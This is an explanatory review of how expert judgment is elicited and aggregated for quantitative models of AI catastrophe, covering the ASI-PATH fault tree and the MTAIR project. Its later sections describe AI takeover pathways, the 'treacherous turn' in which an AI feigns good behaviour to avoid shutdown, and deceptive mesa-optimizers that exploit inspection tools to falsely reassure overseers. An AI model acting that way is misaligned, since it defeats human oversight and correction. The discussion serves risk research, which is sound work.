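# Eliciting expert inputs for causal and quantitative models of AI catastrophe

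## What it means to fill a risk model with expert judgment

A quantitative risk model describes how a harm could come about, using a set of variables with a probability or quantity for each. Engineers have used such models for half a century. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, split a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability, and combined them into an estimate for the whole accident. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) credits it as the first large-scale use of these techniques on a complex engineered system.

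Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, by which researchers mean events such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems, so anyone who models them has to get most of the numbers by asking people. Reactor engineers, by contrast, had failure records for many of their pumps and valves. A planned procedure for asking experts is called an elicitation, and each variable in the model is called a node. Other fields also rely on expert judgment. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, cite a review of 69 environmental risk models in which 18 rested on expert judgment alone and another 41 mixed it with data. AI stands out because its experts differ so widely, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and because it is hard to say why.

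### One question or many

The simplest way to elicit expert judgment is to ask about the outcome directly, without a model. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk, with each expert rating only the categories they knew. For each category, the expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a global democratic collapse. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answered anonymously in three rounds and saw the others' ratings and reasons between rounds. The panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, assuming no new safeguards, was at least 10% for 18 of the 24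 risks. The highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

That 21.5% is hard to interpret. An expert who answers 40% and one who answers 5% might disagree about how soon the capabilities will arrive, or only about whether defences will hold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have pictured different causal pathways to the same level of harm, and they found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. The experts' written reasons help somewhat, but no one can recompute the figure from them. The 24 figures also can't be added to get an overall risk, because the categories overlap (an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon fits two of them) and catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. The researchers never asked for the probability that at least one occurs.

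A modeler can split the risk into steps and ask experts for the probability of each, rather than for one overall estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that narrow questions are easier to answer than ones that require weighing many factors at once. It adds that estimates for each step show which step contributes most to the total risk and where further research would most reduce the uncertainty.

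They also acknowledge that splitting a risk into steps has drawbacks. An expert who directly estimates how likely state hackers are to get into a network can draw on how often such hackers have succeeded, by any route. If the modelers split the break-in into named routes, the estimate omits every route that nobody thought to name. Experts on narrow steps may also picture different mechanisms, so that their combined answers don't describe a coherent sequence of events. With a direct question, such differences stay hidden, but they don't affect the arithmetic because everyone is estimating the same outcome.

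Splitting an estimate into parts also makes more work for the experts. Saeri and colleagues kept their categories broad because finer ones would have meant asking too much of the panel, and Murray and colleagues report that a single detailed model can take its experts up to a month of part-time work. It is unclear whether the extra effort makes the estimates more accurate, and it will probably remain so because there are no catastrophes to check them against. The better argument for splitting is that it gives two people who disagree about the total a way to find the step they disagree on.

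### Chains, trees and networks

A chain of premises is an argument whose steps must all be true for the conclusion to follow. Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI has this form. The probability of the conclusion comes from the product rule, which for three premises reads:

P = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Let A be that some company builds an AI able to attack a power grid unaided, B that someone uses it that way, and C that the attack blacks out a country for a week. An expert who gives 0.8 for A, 0.5 for B given A, and 0.25 for C given A and B arrives at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10. The second and third numbers are conditional probabilities, which assume that the earlier events have happened, so 0.25 is the chance of the blackout once someone has used the AI to attack a grid. If the expert forgets this and enters the overall chance of such a blackout, 0.10,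 as the third number, the answer drops to 0.04, because the expert has discounted for A and B twice.

Long chains of premises also magnify small differences. Six premises at 0.9 each give 0.53, and six at 0.8 give 0.26, so two people who differ by 0.1 on every premise get final probabilities about a factor of two apart.

A fault tree can represent many routes to disaster, while a chain follows only one. The analyst puts the failure at the top and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it, joined by AND and OR gates. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch a fault tree for a disinformation campaign that destabilizes an election. Its branches include convincing synthetic media, human reviewers who fail to detect the fakes, and platform algorithms that amplify them.

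For two independent events with probabilities p and q, an AND gate gives p × q and an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q). If p is 0.10 and q is 0.20, the AND gate gives 0.02 and the OR gate gives 0.28. If the rarer event instead happens only when the more common one does, the OR result falls to 0.20 and the AND result rises fivefold to 0.10. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore produce a large error wherever several safeguards have to fail together. Jackson and colleagues say that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this assumption can rarely be justified. For instance, an AI that is good at writing malware is likely to be good at evading detection. Modeling these dependencies is laborious, since even ten parameters (the numbers a model needs at its nodes) form 45 pairs.

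In a Bayesian network the dependence is explicit. The modeler joins the variables by arrows that never form a loop, and gives each variable a table of conditional probabilities. The table has a row for every combination of states of the variable's parents, meaning the variables whose arrows point to it. The price is size. Drury and colleagues give the number of probabilities that one node requires:

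N = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ) × (s_c − 1)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the numbers of possible states of the n parents, and s_c is the number of states of the node itself. If every variable is yes or no, the node requires 2ⁿ probabilities, which is 4 for two parents, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. If every variable has three states, a single node with five parents requires 486.

A chain needs fewer probabilities because it omits whatever happens after a premise turns out false. Three yes-or-no variables need seven probabilities (1 + 2 + 4) if each depends on all the earlier ones, while a chain needs only three. If a catastrophe could still happen by another route after a premise fails, the chain leaves that route out. Bayesian networks are also limited, since without extensions they cannot represent feedback, such as a race in which each developer's speed pushes the others to go faster.

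### From a diagram to numbers

Whatever form a model takes, its structure has to be set before experts can estimate the numbers. The modelers often draw the structure themselves and have a few specialists check it. Murray and colleagues kept splitting each step until they thought an expert could estimate it, and left out any step that an attack didn't require. The experts who later supply the numbers have to work within these decisions. The decisions matter more because there is no standard way to make them. The workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found no consensus on which form of model suits which AI risk.

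Next, each variable needs an operationalization, a definition precise enough that people would agree whether the event had happened. For example, "blacks out a country" needs to specify what share of households lose power and for how many hours. Even the published safety thresholds that AI developers have promised to act on often use words like "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*.

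Then the modelers choose their experts. Few people know both AI and a field such as power grid defence. Generalist forecasters with good track records are one possible substitute, but it is still unclear whether they can judge technical questions such as how much an AI helps with one step of a cyberattack.

For each node, the modelers ask experts for a best guess and a range, commonly in four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies within the range. An expert might give the third premise of the grid example a best guess of 0.25 and a range of 0.10 to 0.50, with 80% confidence. The range shows how unsure the expert is about the probability. Answering these questions for a whole model can be a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes nine experts who each faced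 50 such four-part questions for one ransomware model.

After the first answers, most procedures let the experts compare notes and revise, and here the established protocols differ:

- IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Experts make a first estimate alone, discuss the results as a group, and then revise in private. The analysts combine the revised answers mathematically, so nobody has to agree with anybody.
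- SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, aims at agreement. A facilitator leads the group towards a single distribution that all its members can accept.
- Cooke's method, after the risk analyst Roger Cooke, weights experts by performance. They answer test questions to which the analysts already know the answers, and experts whose ranges prove both reliable and narrow count for more. This works only if someone can write test questions close to the subject. For ransomware that seems feasible. For the conduct of AI systems decades from now, it is hard to think of any.

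Discussion among experts sometimes calls into question a model's causal structure as well as its numbers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, notes that experts' conversations can bring out alternative causal models. A team that has already fixed the model's structure then has to choose between revising it and collecting numbers for a model that some of its experts do not believe.

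The last two steps are aggregation, which combines the experts' answers, and propagation, which runs the combined answers through the model to get a result. For propagation, most teams use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer randomly draws a value for each node from the range the experts gave, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of results instead of a single figure.

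### How to average, and when

Three rules for combining experts' probabilities come up repeatedly. The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts. The median is the middle probability. To calculate the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), takes the nth root of the product of all n experts' odds, and converts the result back into a probability.

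The choice of aggregation rule matters most when experts are far apart. If three experts answer 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50, the mean is 0.20, the median 0.10 and the geometric mean of odds 0.094. If the most sceptical expert says 0.001 instead of 0.01, the mean barely moves and the median doesn't change, but the geometric mean of odds falls by about half, to 0.046. It is sensitive to the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand, which is arguably right for rare catastrophes. However, a single expert who answers zero also forces the group's answer to zero.

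A less obvious choice is whether to average the experts' probabilities before or after multiplying them. Suppose a chain has two steps, and one expert gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Each expert then puts the probability of the outcome at 0.09. But if an analyst averages each step first, both averages are 0.5 and the product is 0.25, nearly three times what either expert believes. Using the median or the geometric mean of odds instead gives the same result, because both are also 0.5 at each step.

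Averaging by step can also make the total too low. If one expert gives 0.9 on both steps and the other gives 0.1 on both, their totals are 0.81 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.41, while averaging by step again yields 0.25. In general, the mean of the experts' products equals the product of the step means plus the covariance of their answers on the two steps. Averaging by step omits this covariance, which is positive when experts who give higher probabilities on one step tend to give higher probabilities on the other.

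Combining different experts' estimates at each step of a model can distort the total. Murray and colleagues avoid this by picking one expert at random for each simulation run and taking every number from that person. The method works only if each expert has answered for the whole model, and they kept the same group throughout. A project that assigns each step to a different specialist has no complete set of answers from anyone, so it has to combine estimates by step even if that distorts the total.

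Even careful averaging does not explain why the experts differed. There are three broad possibilities. They may have interpreted a term differently and so answered different questions. They may accept the same model and understand its terms the same way but give different numbers, which is parametric disagreement. Or they may disagree about which variables, links or outcomes the model should contain, which is structural disagreement. In that case, a number from someone who rejects the model is hard to interpret.

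## Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments as numbers in a fault tree

The easiest way to get experts' views into a risk model is to read what they have already published. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) examined a dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across a wide range of tasks. Baum and his colleagues turned each side's arguments into probabilities and ran them through a fault tree. As far as they knew, nobody had modeled disagreement about superintelligence this way before.

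### Six conditions for a catastrophe

The fault tree is called ASI-PATH, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) based its structure on the published literature. They put no numbers in it because they thought that estimating them properly would take much more research. The tree covers one kind of scenario, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software, and repeated improvements turn it into a superintelligence. The superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough of a lead to take over the world, and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

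Six conditions make up the top level of the tree:

1. Superintelligence is possible by this route.
2. Someone creates a seed AI, and it starts to improve itself.
3. Containment fails. Containment is anything that keeps the AI from a decisive advantage, such as limits on its self-improvement or other AIs that police it.
4. Humans fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI fails to give itself safe goals.
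6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

AND gates join all six, so the probability of catastrophe is their product:

P = P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄ × P₅ × P₆

At this level, ASI-PATH is a chain of premises drawn as a tree, and its numbers have to be conditional probabilities. For example, P₅ is the probability that the AI fails to correct its goals, given that humans have got them wrong.

The lower levels of the tree are less settled. Barrett and Baum labeled two gates "AND/OR?" because they didn't know which kind was right. One of these gates joins four types of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI before launch. If any one measure is enough to make the AI's goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when all four fail, which calls for an AND gate. If all four are needed, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, which calls for an OR gate. If each measure has an independent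 0.5 chance of failing, the AND gate gives a failure probability of 0.06 and the OR gate gives 0.94. Barrett and Baum suggested giving each version of the tree its own probability. Baum and colleagues used only the top level, so their single number P₄ has to cover all of this uncertainty.

### Three points of dispute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for worry in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Ben Goertzel, who leads an open-source project to build human-level AI, replied in two articles. In *Superintelligence*, a long review named after the book, Goertzel (2015) objected that Bostrom had shown disaster to be possible and then written as if it were likely. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel (2016) argued that an AI will probably adopt human values in earnest if it learns them by interacting with people as its intelligence rises towards theirs.

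Baum and colleagues picked out three disagreements and matched each to a parameter. One is whether people would notice an AI's bad values in time. Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well because it expects people to shut it down otherwise, then reveals its real aims once it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel doubts that an AI below human level could keep up the deception, because webs of lies quickly get complicated. Baum and colleagues named this view the "sordid stumble", in which the AI reveals its bad values before it has learned to deceive. They linked the dispute to P₃, since people who spot bad values early have a better chance of containing the AI.

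P₄ concerns how hard it is to give an AI values that people would want it to have. Bostrom argues that an AI whose only goal is to count grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Goertzel accepts that human values are hard to learn but points out that AI systems keep getting better at learning complex things. The paper calls these positions the "difficulty thesis" and the "weak difficulty thesis", labels that Goertzel took from Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015).

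P₅ depends on whether an AI that starts with bad values might acquire better ones. Bostrom expects it to protect its existing goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still wants them. Goertzel suspects that nearly all superintelligent minds will converge on universal values centred on joy, growth and choice.

### Numbers that neither man gave

Baum and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves, trying to be faithful to what Bostrom and Goertzel had written, and then chose weights to express how convincing they found each position. They did not interview either man. They thank Goertzel for comments on a draft, but they don't report asking him or Bostrom for a number.

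| Parameter | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₃: containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| P₄: humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| P₅: the AI fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

Readers can usually tell from a written argument which way a probability should move, but not how far. Containment is more likely to fail if Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn than if Goertzel is right, but nothing either man wrote implies that the difference is 0.1. Baum and colleagues kept the difference small because containment also depends on matters outside this dispute, such as how fast the AI improves. They used larger differences for P₄ and P₅, which the arguments address more directly.

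That reasoning is sensible, but it is compatible with a wide range of values for P₄. The weak difficulty thesis holds that human values are harder to learn than most other concepts, and a P₄ of 0.1 or 0.7 would fit that claim about as well as 0.4 does. With 0.1, Goertzel's overall risk would be about 20 times lower than Bostrom's, and with 0.7 it would be about three times lower. The table also has no ranges, so readers can't tell how sure either man was.

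The researchers sided with Goertzel on P₃ because the AI systems of 2017 could learn complex tasks such as recognizing faces but were far from able to outwit people with elaborate lies. The progress in learning complex tasks also made them think, less confidently, that an AI could learn human values. They sided with Bostrom on P₅ because they saw no reason for AIs with different designs and experiences to end up with the same values. The weight of 0.9 on the sordid stumble therefore depends partly on what AI could not yet do in 2017, and anyone reusing the model would have to set it again.

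### From the table to a total

For each disputed parameter, the weighted value is:

Pₙ = Wₙ × Bₙ + (1 − Wₙ) × Gₙ

Here Bₙ and Gₙ are the values chosen for Bostrom and Goertzel, and Wₙ is the weight on Bostrom's position. For P₄ this gives 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. Baum and colleagues set P₁, P₂ and P₆ to 1, which leaves the product of the other three. They reported four results:

- With Bostrom's values alone, 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.51.
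- With Goertzel's values alone, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.
- With equal weights, 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 = 0.26.
- With the researchers' own weights, 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905 = 0.25.

Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's. The difference comes from three inputs to the model: Bostrom's value is 1.2 times Goertzel's on containment, 2.25 times on whether humans can give the AI safe goals, and 1.9 times on whether the AI can be corrected by humans. If the numbers were right, settling the argument about treacherous turns would barely narrow the gap, and research on how well AI can learn human values would narrow it most.

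The last two results are close by coincidence. Compared with equal weights, the researchers' own weights lower P₃ and P₄ towards Goertzel's values and raise P₅ towards Bostrom's, and these changes nearly cancel. If they had fully adopted the position they preferred on each point, the result would have been 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.19.

The equal-weight figure of 0.26 also depends on averaging each step before multiplying. Averaging the two men's totals instead gives 0.31. Averaging by step is easier to defend here than in most elicitations, because a reader can reasonably believe Bostrom on one point and Goertzel on another. But it assumes that being right on one point is independent of being right on the next, which is doubtful. For example, Goertzel argues in an earlier version of the 2016 article, posted online by the emerging-technologies think tank IEET, that an AI with little computing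 power to spare will find it easier to adopt human values than to fake them. If so, both P₃ and P₄ are lower.

Baum and colleagues acknowledged weaknesses in their estimates. They had no justification for setting three parameters to 1. They thought P₁ and P₆ might be close to 1 but expected P₂, the chance that anyone creates a seed AI, to be much lower. If P₂ were 0.2, their total of 0.25 would fall to 0.05. They had also assumed that either Bostrom or Goertzel was right on each point, though both could be wrong, and they warned that allowing for other positions could push the total almost anywhere between 0 and 1. They had put little effort into the individual numbers, some of which might be off by orders of magnitude. The values would also depend on factors such as the AI's design, the measures used to contain it and how hard people tried to teach it good values.

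Their conclusion that Bostrom and Goertzel would seem to agree that superintelligence is a major risk looks too strong. They inferred this after noting that even a 0.10 chance of global catastrophe is extremely high, but they had picked the underlying numbers themselves, with three of the six parameters at their maximum. In his 2015 review, Goertzel put the odds of advanced AI killing everyone at "not that high".

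### Whether to lock the AI in

Baum and colleagues also used the model to consider how strictly to confine an AI. Confinement means preventing the AI from exchanging information with the outside world without permission, for instance by disconnecting it from the internet and keeping it in a cage that blocks radio signals. Stricter confinement should make containment less likely to fail, and so lower P₃. But it could also raise P₄, because an AI with little contact with people has less opportunity to learn what they value.

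The researchers read Bostrom as worrying about P₃ and favouring strong confinement, and Goertzel as worrying about P₄ and favouring openness. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) argued that an AI engaged with human minds while it modifies itself is less likely to veer in an unwanted direction.

The paper doesn't calculate the trade-off, but its table shows how the two positions could lead to opposite advice about confinement, even if both sides agreed on its effects. Suppose strict confinement cuts P₃ to 0.3 but makes it impossible to teach the AI good values, so that P₄ rises to 1. With Bostrom's values, the product of the two falls from 0.54 to 0.30, so confinement helps. With Goertzel's, it rises from 0.20 to 0.30, so confinement does harm. Baum and colleagues suggest that if developers could put a good record of human decisions and ethical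 thinking inside the confined environment, P₄ might hardly rise, and strong confinement would look better.

The evidence for Bostrom's side of this example is weak, though. The quoted passage is about isolating the scientists on an international AI project and doesn't mention isolating the AI. The quotation also leaves out the word "Perhaps", which begins the sentence in Bostrom's book.

### What an interview could have caught

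An interviewer could have cleared up the confinement passage with one question. The value of P₅ chosen for Goertzel has a similar problem. In the version that IEET posted, Goertzel mentions universal values only "in passing", says that the main argument doesn't depend on them, and adds that they might well permit value systems that people today would find abhorrent. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this last point but still had to turn the aside into a number. In a much later interview, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira pressed Goertzel on the same question. Goertzel thought that an AI with bad values might converge on good ones but had not found a convincing argument that it would.

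When Shapira asked for a probability of doom, Goertzel answered "π percent" and said there was no rational way to estimate it. His figure is about a third of the 0.10 that Baum and colleagues had calculated, but it was plainly not a considered estimate. A researcher who works from texts can assign a probability to someone who would refuse to give one, and readers of the table cannot tell when this has happened.

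The more serious problem is that Goertzel might not have accepted the tree. The 2015 review lists the main steps in Bostrom's argument and says where Goertzel disagrees. Goertzel tends to agree that an AI that starts with human-friendly goals will probably drift away from them if it can modify itself freely. Goertzel disagrees most sharply about what happens afterwards, doubting that an AI without human values would wipe people out. It might, for example, go elsewhere and leave them alone.

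ASI-PATH has no separate parameter for that doubt, and none of the three disputes that Baum and colleagues chose covers it. Drift has no separate parameter either. Barrett and Baum treat it as one way humans can fail to give the AI safe goals, so it belongs inside P₄. But the 0.4 chosen for Goertzel comes from the weak difficulty thesis, which concerns how hard human values are to learn, so it doesn't address whether an AI would keep them. Baum and colleagues noticed that convergence on universal values could make a well-behaved AI worse, but in their calculation convergence can only reduce the risk.

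Goertzel's doubt that such an AI would wipe people out is a disagreement about the fault tree's structure, but the method recorded only disagreements about its parameter values. Baum and colleagues ended by calling for formal surveys of experts, which would have replaced their guesses with the experts' own numbers. But a survey that asked Goertzel only for P₃, P₄ and P₅ would still have missed what the 2015 review presents as the main disagreement. To find it, someone would have had to ask whether the tree's structure was right before asking for numbers.

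## The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) planned to ask experts how a model should be built before asking them for probabilities. By 2021 its team had drawn a large map of the debates about AI risk and hoped to turn it into a model that could calculate how likely various catastrophes were. The map is public, but as far as the public record shows, the project never produced the experts' probabilities.

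### From a diagram to a project

The project grew out of a diagram of disputed questions in AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, published the diagram in August 2019 in *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019). They wanted to help researchers find the cruxes behind their arguments, meaning the questions whose answers would change someone's view. They listed 15 hypotheses as questions, including whether the first AI to match humans at almost all economically relevant thinking would act like a single agent pursuing goals, and whether AI capabilities would jump suddenly on the way to that point. They left out premises that safety researchers already seemed to share.

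Arrows linked each answer to the scenarios and research approaches it favoured. Someone who expects a sudden jump, for instance, has less reason to rely on fixing an AI's faults as they appear, because there would be little time for trial and error. Cottier and Shah described the arrows as evidence or loose relations rather than strict logic, and told readers to check the reasoning written beside them. One commenter pointed out that the diagram left out deliberate misuse of AI and the question of whether developers would be careful without being pushed. The commenter was told in reply that the second point was indeed a crux and that other people were already working on more detailed models.

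MTAIR added hypotheses and newer research to the diagram and tried to make it quantitative. Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory led the project. The laboratory paid for the first year, when the project was called "AI Forecasting: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?", and team members from elsewhere worked as volunteers. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, provided most of the later funding. The team listed 16 members, including Cottier. They published eight posts from July 2021 onwards and a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

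### How the model is arranged

The team built the model in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating decision models. Ovals and boxes stand for variables, arrows connect them, and small squares mark AND, OR and NOT. The team grouped related variables into modules, which are smaller models inside the large one.

Much of the model concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team defined this as machines that can, alone or together, perform almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that humans perform, or quickly learn to. The main modules cover:

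- **Priors:** what human evolution, the brain, human culture, machine learning and the history of AI suggest about how hard it is to improve intelligence.
- **Paths to HLMI:** when it might arrive and by what method, such as deep learning or a software copy of a human brain, given progress in hardware and algorithms.
- **Takeoff:** how quickly AI and the economy would advance after HLMI, and whether a few systems would hold most of the capability.
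- **Learned optimization:** whether training could produce an AI with goals that its developers did not intend.
- **Safety research:** whether particular research programmes could succeed in time.
- **Failure modes:** the routes from HLMI to a catastrophe.

The priors module separates how likely a claim is from how much it matters. For example, neuroscientists may be fairly sure whether the human neocortex has a uniform structure but much less sure what that implies for AI. The team therefore wanted separate judgments of how likely the claim is to be true and how much more likely it would be in a world where AI is easy to improve at the human level than in one where it is hard. If a uniform neocortex is 1.5 times as likely in the "easy" world, someone who gives that world a 50% probability should raise it to 60% on learning that the neocortex is uniform.

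The module combines many such claims with a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the ratios as if the claims were independent. Some of the claims plainly overlap, since the evidence from machine learning and from the history of AI both rest partly on the observation that more computing power has brought better results. Two ratios of 1.5 would move the same person to 69%, even if the second claim largely repeated the first.

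For the takeoff module, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Martin and Eth, 2021) expressed some well-known positions as answers to the model's questions. It used the published views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk; Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher; and Robin Hanson, an economist. It also included the position of a generic sceptic.

| Model output | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
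|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress feeds on itself and becomes explosive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Capabilities jump suddenly around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Keeps accelerating, with no significant intermediate doublings | Keeps accelerating, with intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Many systems have comparable power | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

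Martin and Eth inferred these answers from texts, as Baum and colleagues did with Bostrom and Goertzel, but they mostly recorded a yes or no, where Baum and colleagues had to invent a probability. The table shows that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether there will be a sudden jump and who will hold power afterwards, but not how much either disagreement changes the chance of a catastrophe.

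The safety research module was the least finished. The team could not work out how several research programmes were supposed to reduce risk. When they tried to model the dispute over one of them, a programme on the mathematical foundations of reliable agents, they found people disagreed about what the dispute was. They wrote up three possible versions, but the discussion that followed reached no consensus, and they put a simpler placeholder in the model.

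### From a training method to a catastrophe

One path through the model begins with how developers build HLMI. If they train it as they train current neural networks, a training algorithm searches for a learned algorithm that performs well. In *Modeling Risks From Learned Optimization*, Cottier (2021) considered the possibility that the learned algorithm is itself an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer, which searches for ways to achieve its own goal. In Cottier's example, developers want an algorithm that finds the way out of any maze, but every door in the training mazes is red, including the exit. The algorithm might learn to look for the next red door. It would do well in training, but in a maze with a blue exit it would efficiently find a red door instead of the exit.

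In the model, HLMI has this kind of failure if four things are true:

1. It contains a mesa-optimizer.
2. The mesa-optimizer behaves as intended in training, but its goal would not hold up elsewhere.
3. The mismatch is serious enough that HLMI is not corrigible, meaning that people cannot reliably correct it.
4. The people in charge fail to stop its deployment.

AND gates join the four steps, and each is conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities would multiply like those of Carlsmith's premises. Each step also depends on variables earlier in the model. The fourth occurs if the overseers fail either to notice the danger or to coordinate to stop it. A mesa-optimizer that deceives them is harder to notice. Tools for inspecting an AI's workings might help, but Cottier allowed that they could make matters worse, because a deceptive system could exploit the tools' weaknesses and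 falsely reassure its overseers.

A failure here makes HLMI less corrigible, which makes it harder to fix problems as they arise. In the model described in *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Martin, 2021), HLMI is misaligned if it is built, nobody found a way to align it beforehand, and nobody can correct its course afterwards. Correction is less likely to work if AI advances quickly, so the takeoff module is also an input to this step.

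On this path, the leading HLMI project must then gain a decisive strategic advantage, the same world-dominating lead that appears in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. The project must be able to gain it and choose to pursue it. One way to gain it is to outgrow everyone else until the project accounts for more than half of the world economy. If a project starts with a thousandth of world output, it must double about ten times relative to the rest of the world to reach half. If each doubling takes a month, it needs a lead of about ten months over its rivals. Cottier, Eth and Martin treated this as an upper bound on the advantage needed, because people have often taken over countries by political manipulation without first owning half of the economy.

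The path ends at a node called "Catastrophically Misaligned HLMI", which is true if the leading project gains the advantage and is misaligned. A project also counts as misaligned if its AI is obedient but the people directing it would use it to cause an existential catastrophe. A separate group of outcomes, called "Loss of Control", covers worlds where nobody gains a decisive advantage. In the first, many AI systems pursue imperfect substitutes for what people want until civilization goes irreversibly wrong. In the second, misaligned systems collectively take power. In the third, AI does what its users want, but competition between them destroys most of what they value.

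These nodes all mark points of no return rather than the catastrophe itself, which the team assumed was very likely to follow. Cottier, Eth and Martin also thought their logic was too black-and-white. It left out recovery from a temporary loss of control, and worlds where some HLMI systems are aligned and others are not.

The learned-optimization module is also limited as a tool for eliciting numbers because Cottier based it mostly on one paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and did not explicitly model competing perspectives. An expert who thinks the paper describes the problem in the wrong way could enter a low probability for the first step. The expert would then appear in the model as an optimist about mesa-optimizers, even though their objection was to the module itself.

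### Arrows that can run backwards

An arrow from A to B in MTAIR's model means only that learning about A should change your estimate of B. The arrow can also be causal, but it doesn't have to be. This differs from many risk diagrams, where an arrow means that A helps cause B.

Martin and Eth give an example that looks backwards. An arrow runs from the date of HLMI to the number of scientific breakthroughs still needed to build it. The date obviously doesn't cause the number. But if HLMI is coming soon, there are probably few breakthroughs left. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that only a few are needed, and thinks HLMI would arrive within 20 years with probability 0.6 if so and 0.1 if not. On learning that it will arrive within 20 years, that person should raise the 30% to:

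(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72

This suits a map of debates because people reason from whatever evidence they have. For example, a forecaster might have a view about dates based on long-run trends in computing, but no direct view about breakthroughs.

The drawback is that the model can mislead someone who uses it to choose a policy. If governments delayed HLMI by banning large training runs, the date would change but the number of breakthroughs needed would not. A user who changed the date in the model to represent the ban would get the wrong answer. The team hoped that the finished model could estimate whether a given approach would prevent a catastrophe, but that calculation is only safe along arrows that are causal. Experts supplying the numbers would need the same warning, because they could easily mistake "How many breakthroughs remain, if HLMI arrives by 2040?" for a question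 about what an early arrival would cause, when it is about what an early arrival would be evidence for.

### The plan for numbers

The team thought that in a field where people agree on what matters, a modeler could have experts check the model's structure, then collect their estimates and run a Monte Carlo simulation.

They did not think this would be enough for AI. Some disagreements about AI are parametric, such as whether superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 or a 90% chance of not arriving before 2050. Others are structural, such as whether AI will be aligned by default or whether almost no possible AI would be. The team therefore planned to collect beliefs about structure as well as numbers, and to let users replace any of them with their own. The simulation could use a chosen subset of experts or a weighted average of them all. Running it for one expert at a time would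 keep each person's answers together, but taking a weighted average at every node would bring back the distortion from averaging before multiplying.

They also wanted the model to allow for reasons to distrust it. They called these "meta-uncertainties", which a sensible decision maker would consider but which don't belong to any particular node. The main example was the unreliability of long-range forecasting. Others were the reliability of expert elicitation, the chance that the team had drawn the wrong structure or picked the wrong historical comparisons, cognitive biases, and possibilities that nobody had thought of.

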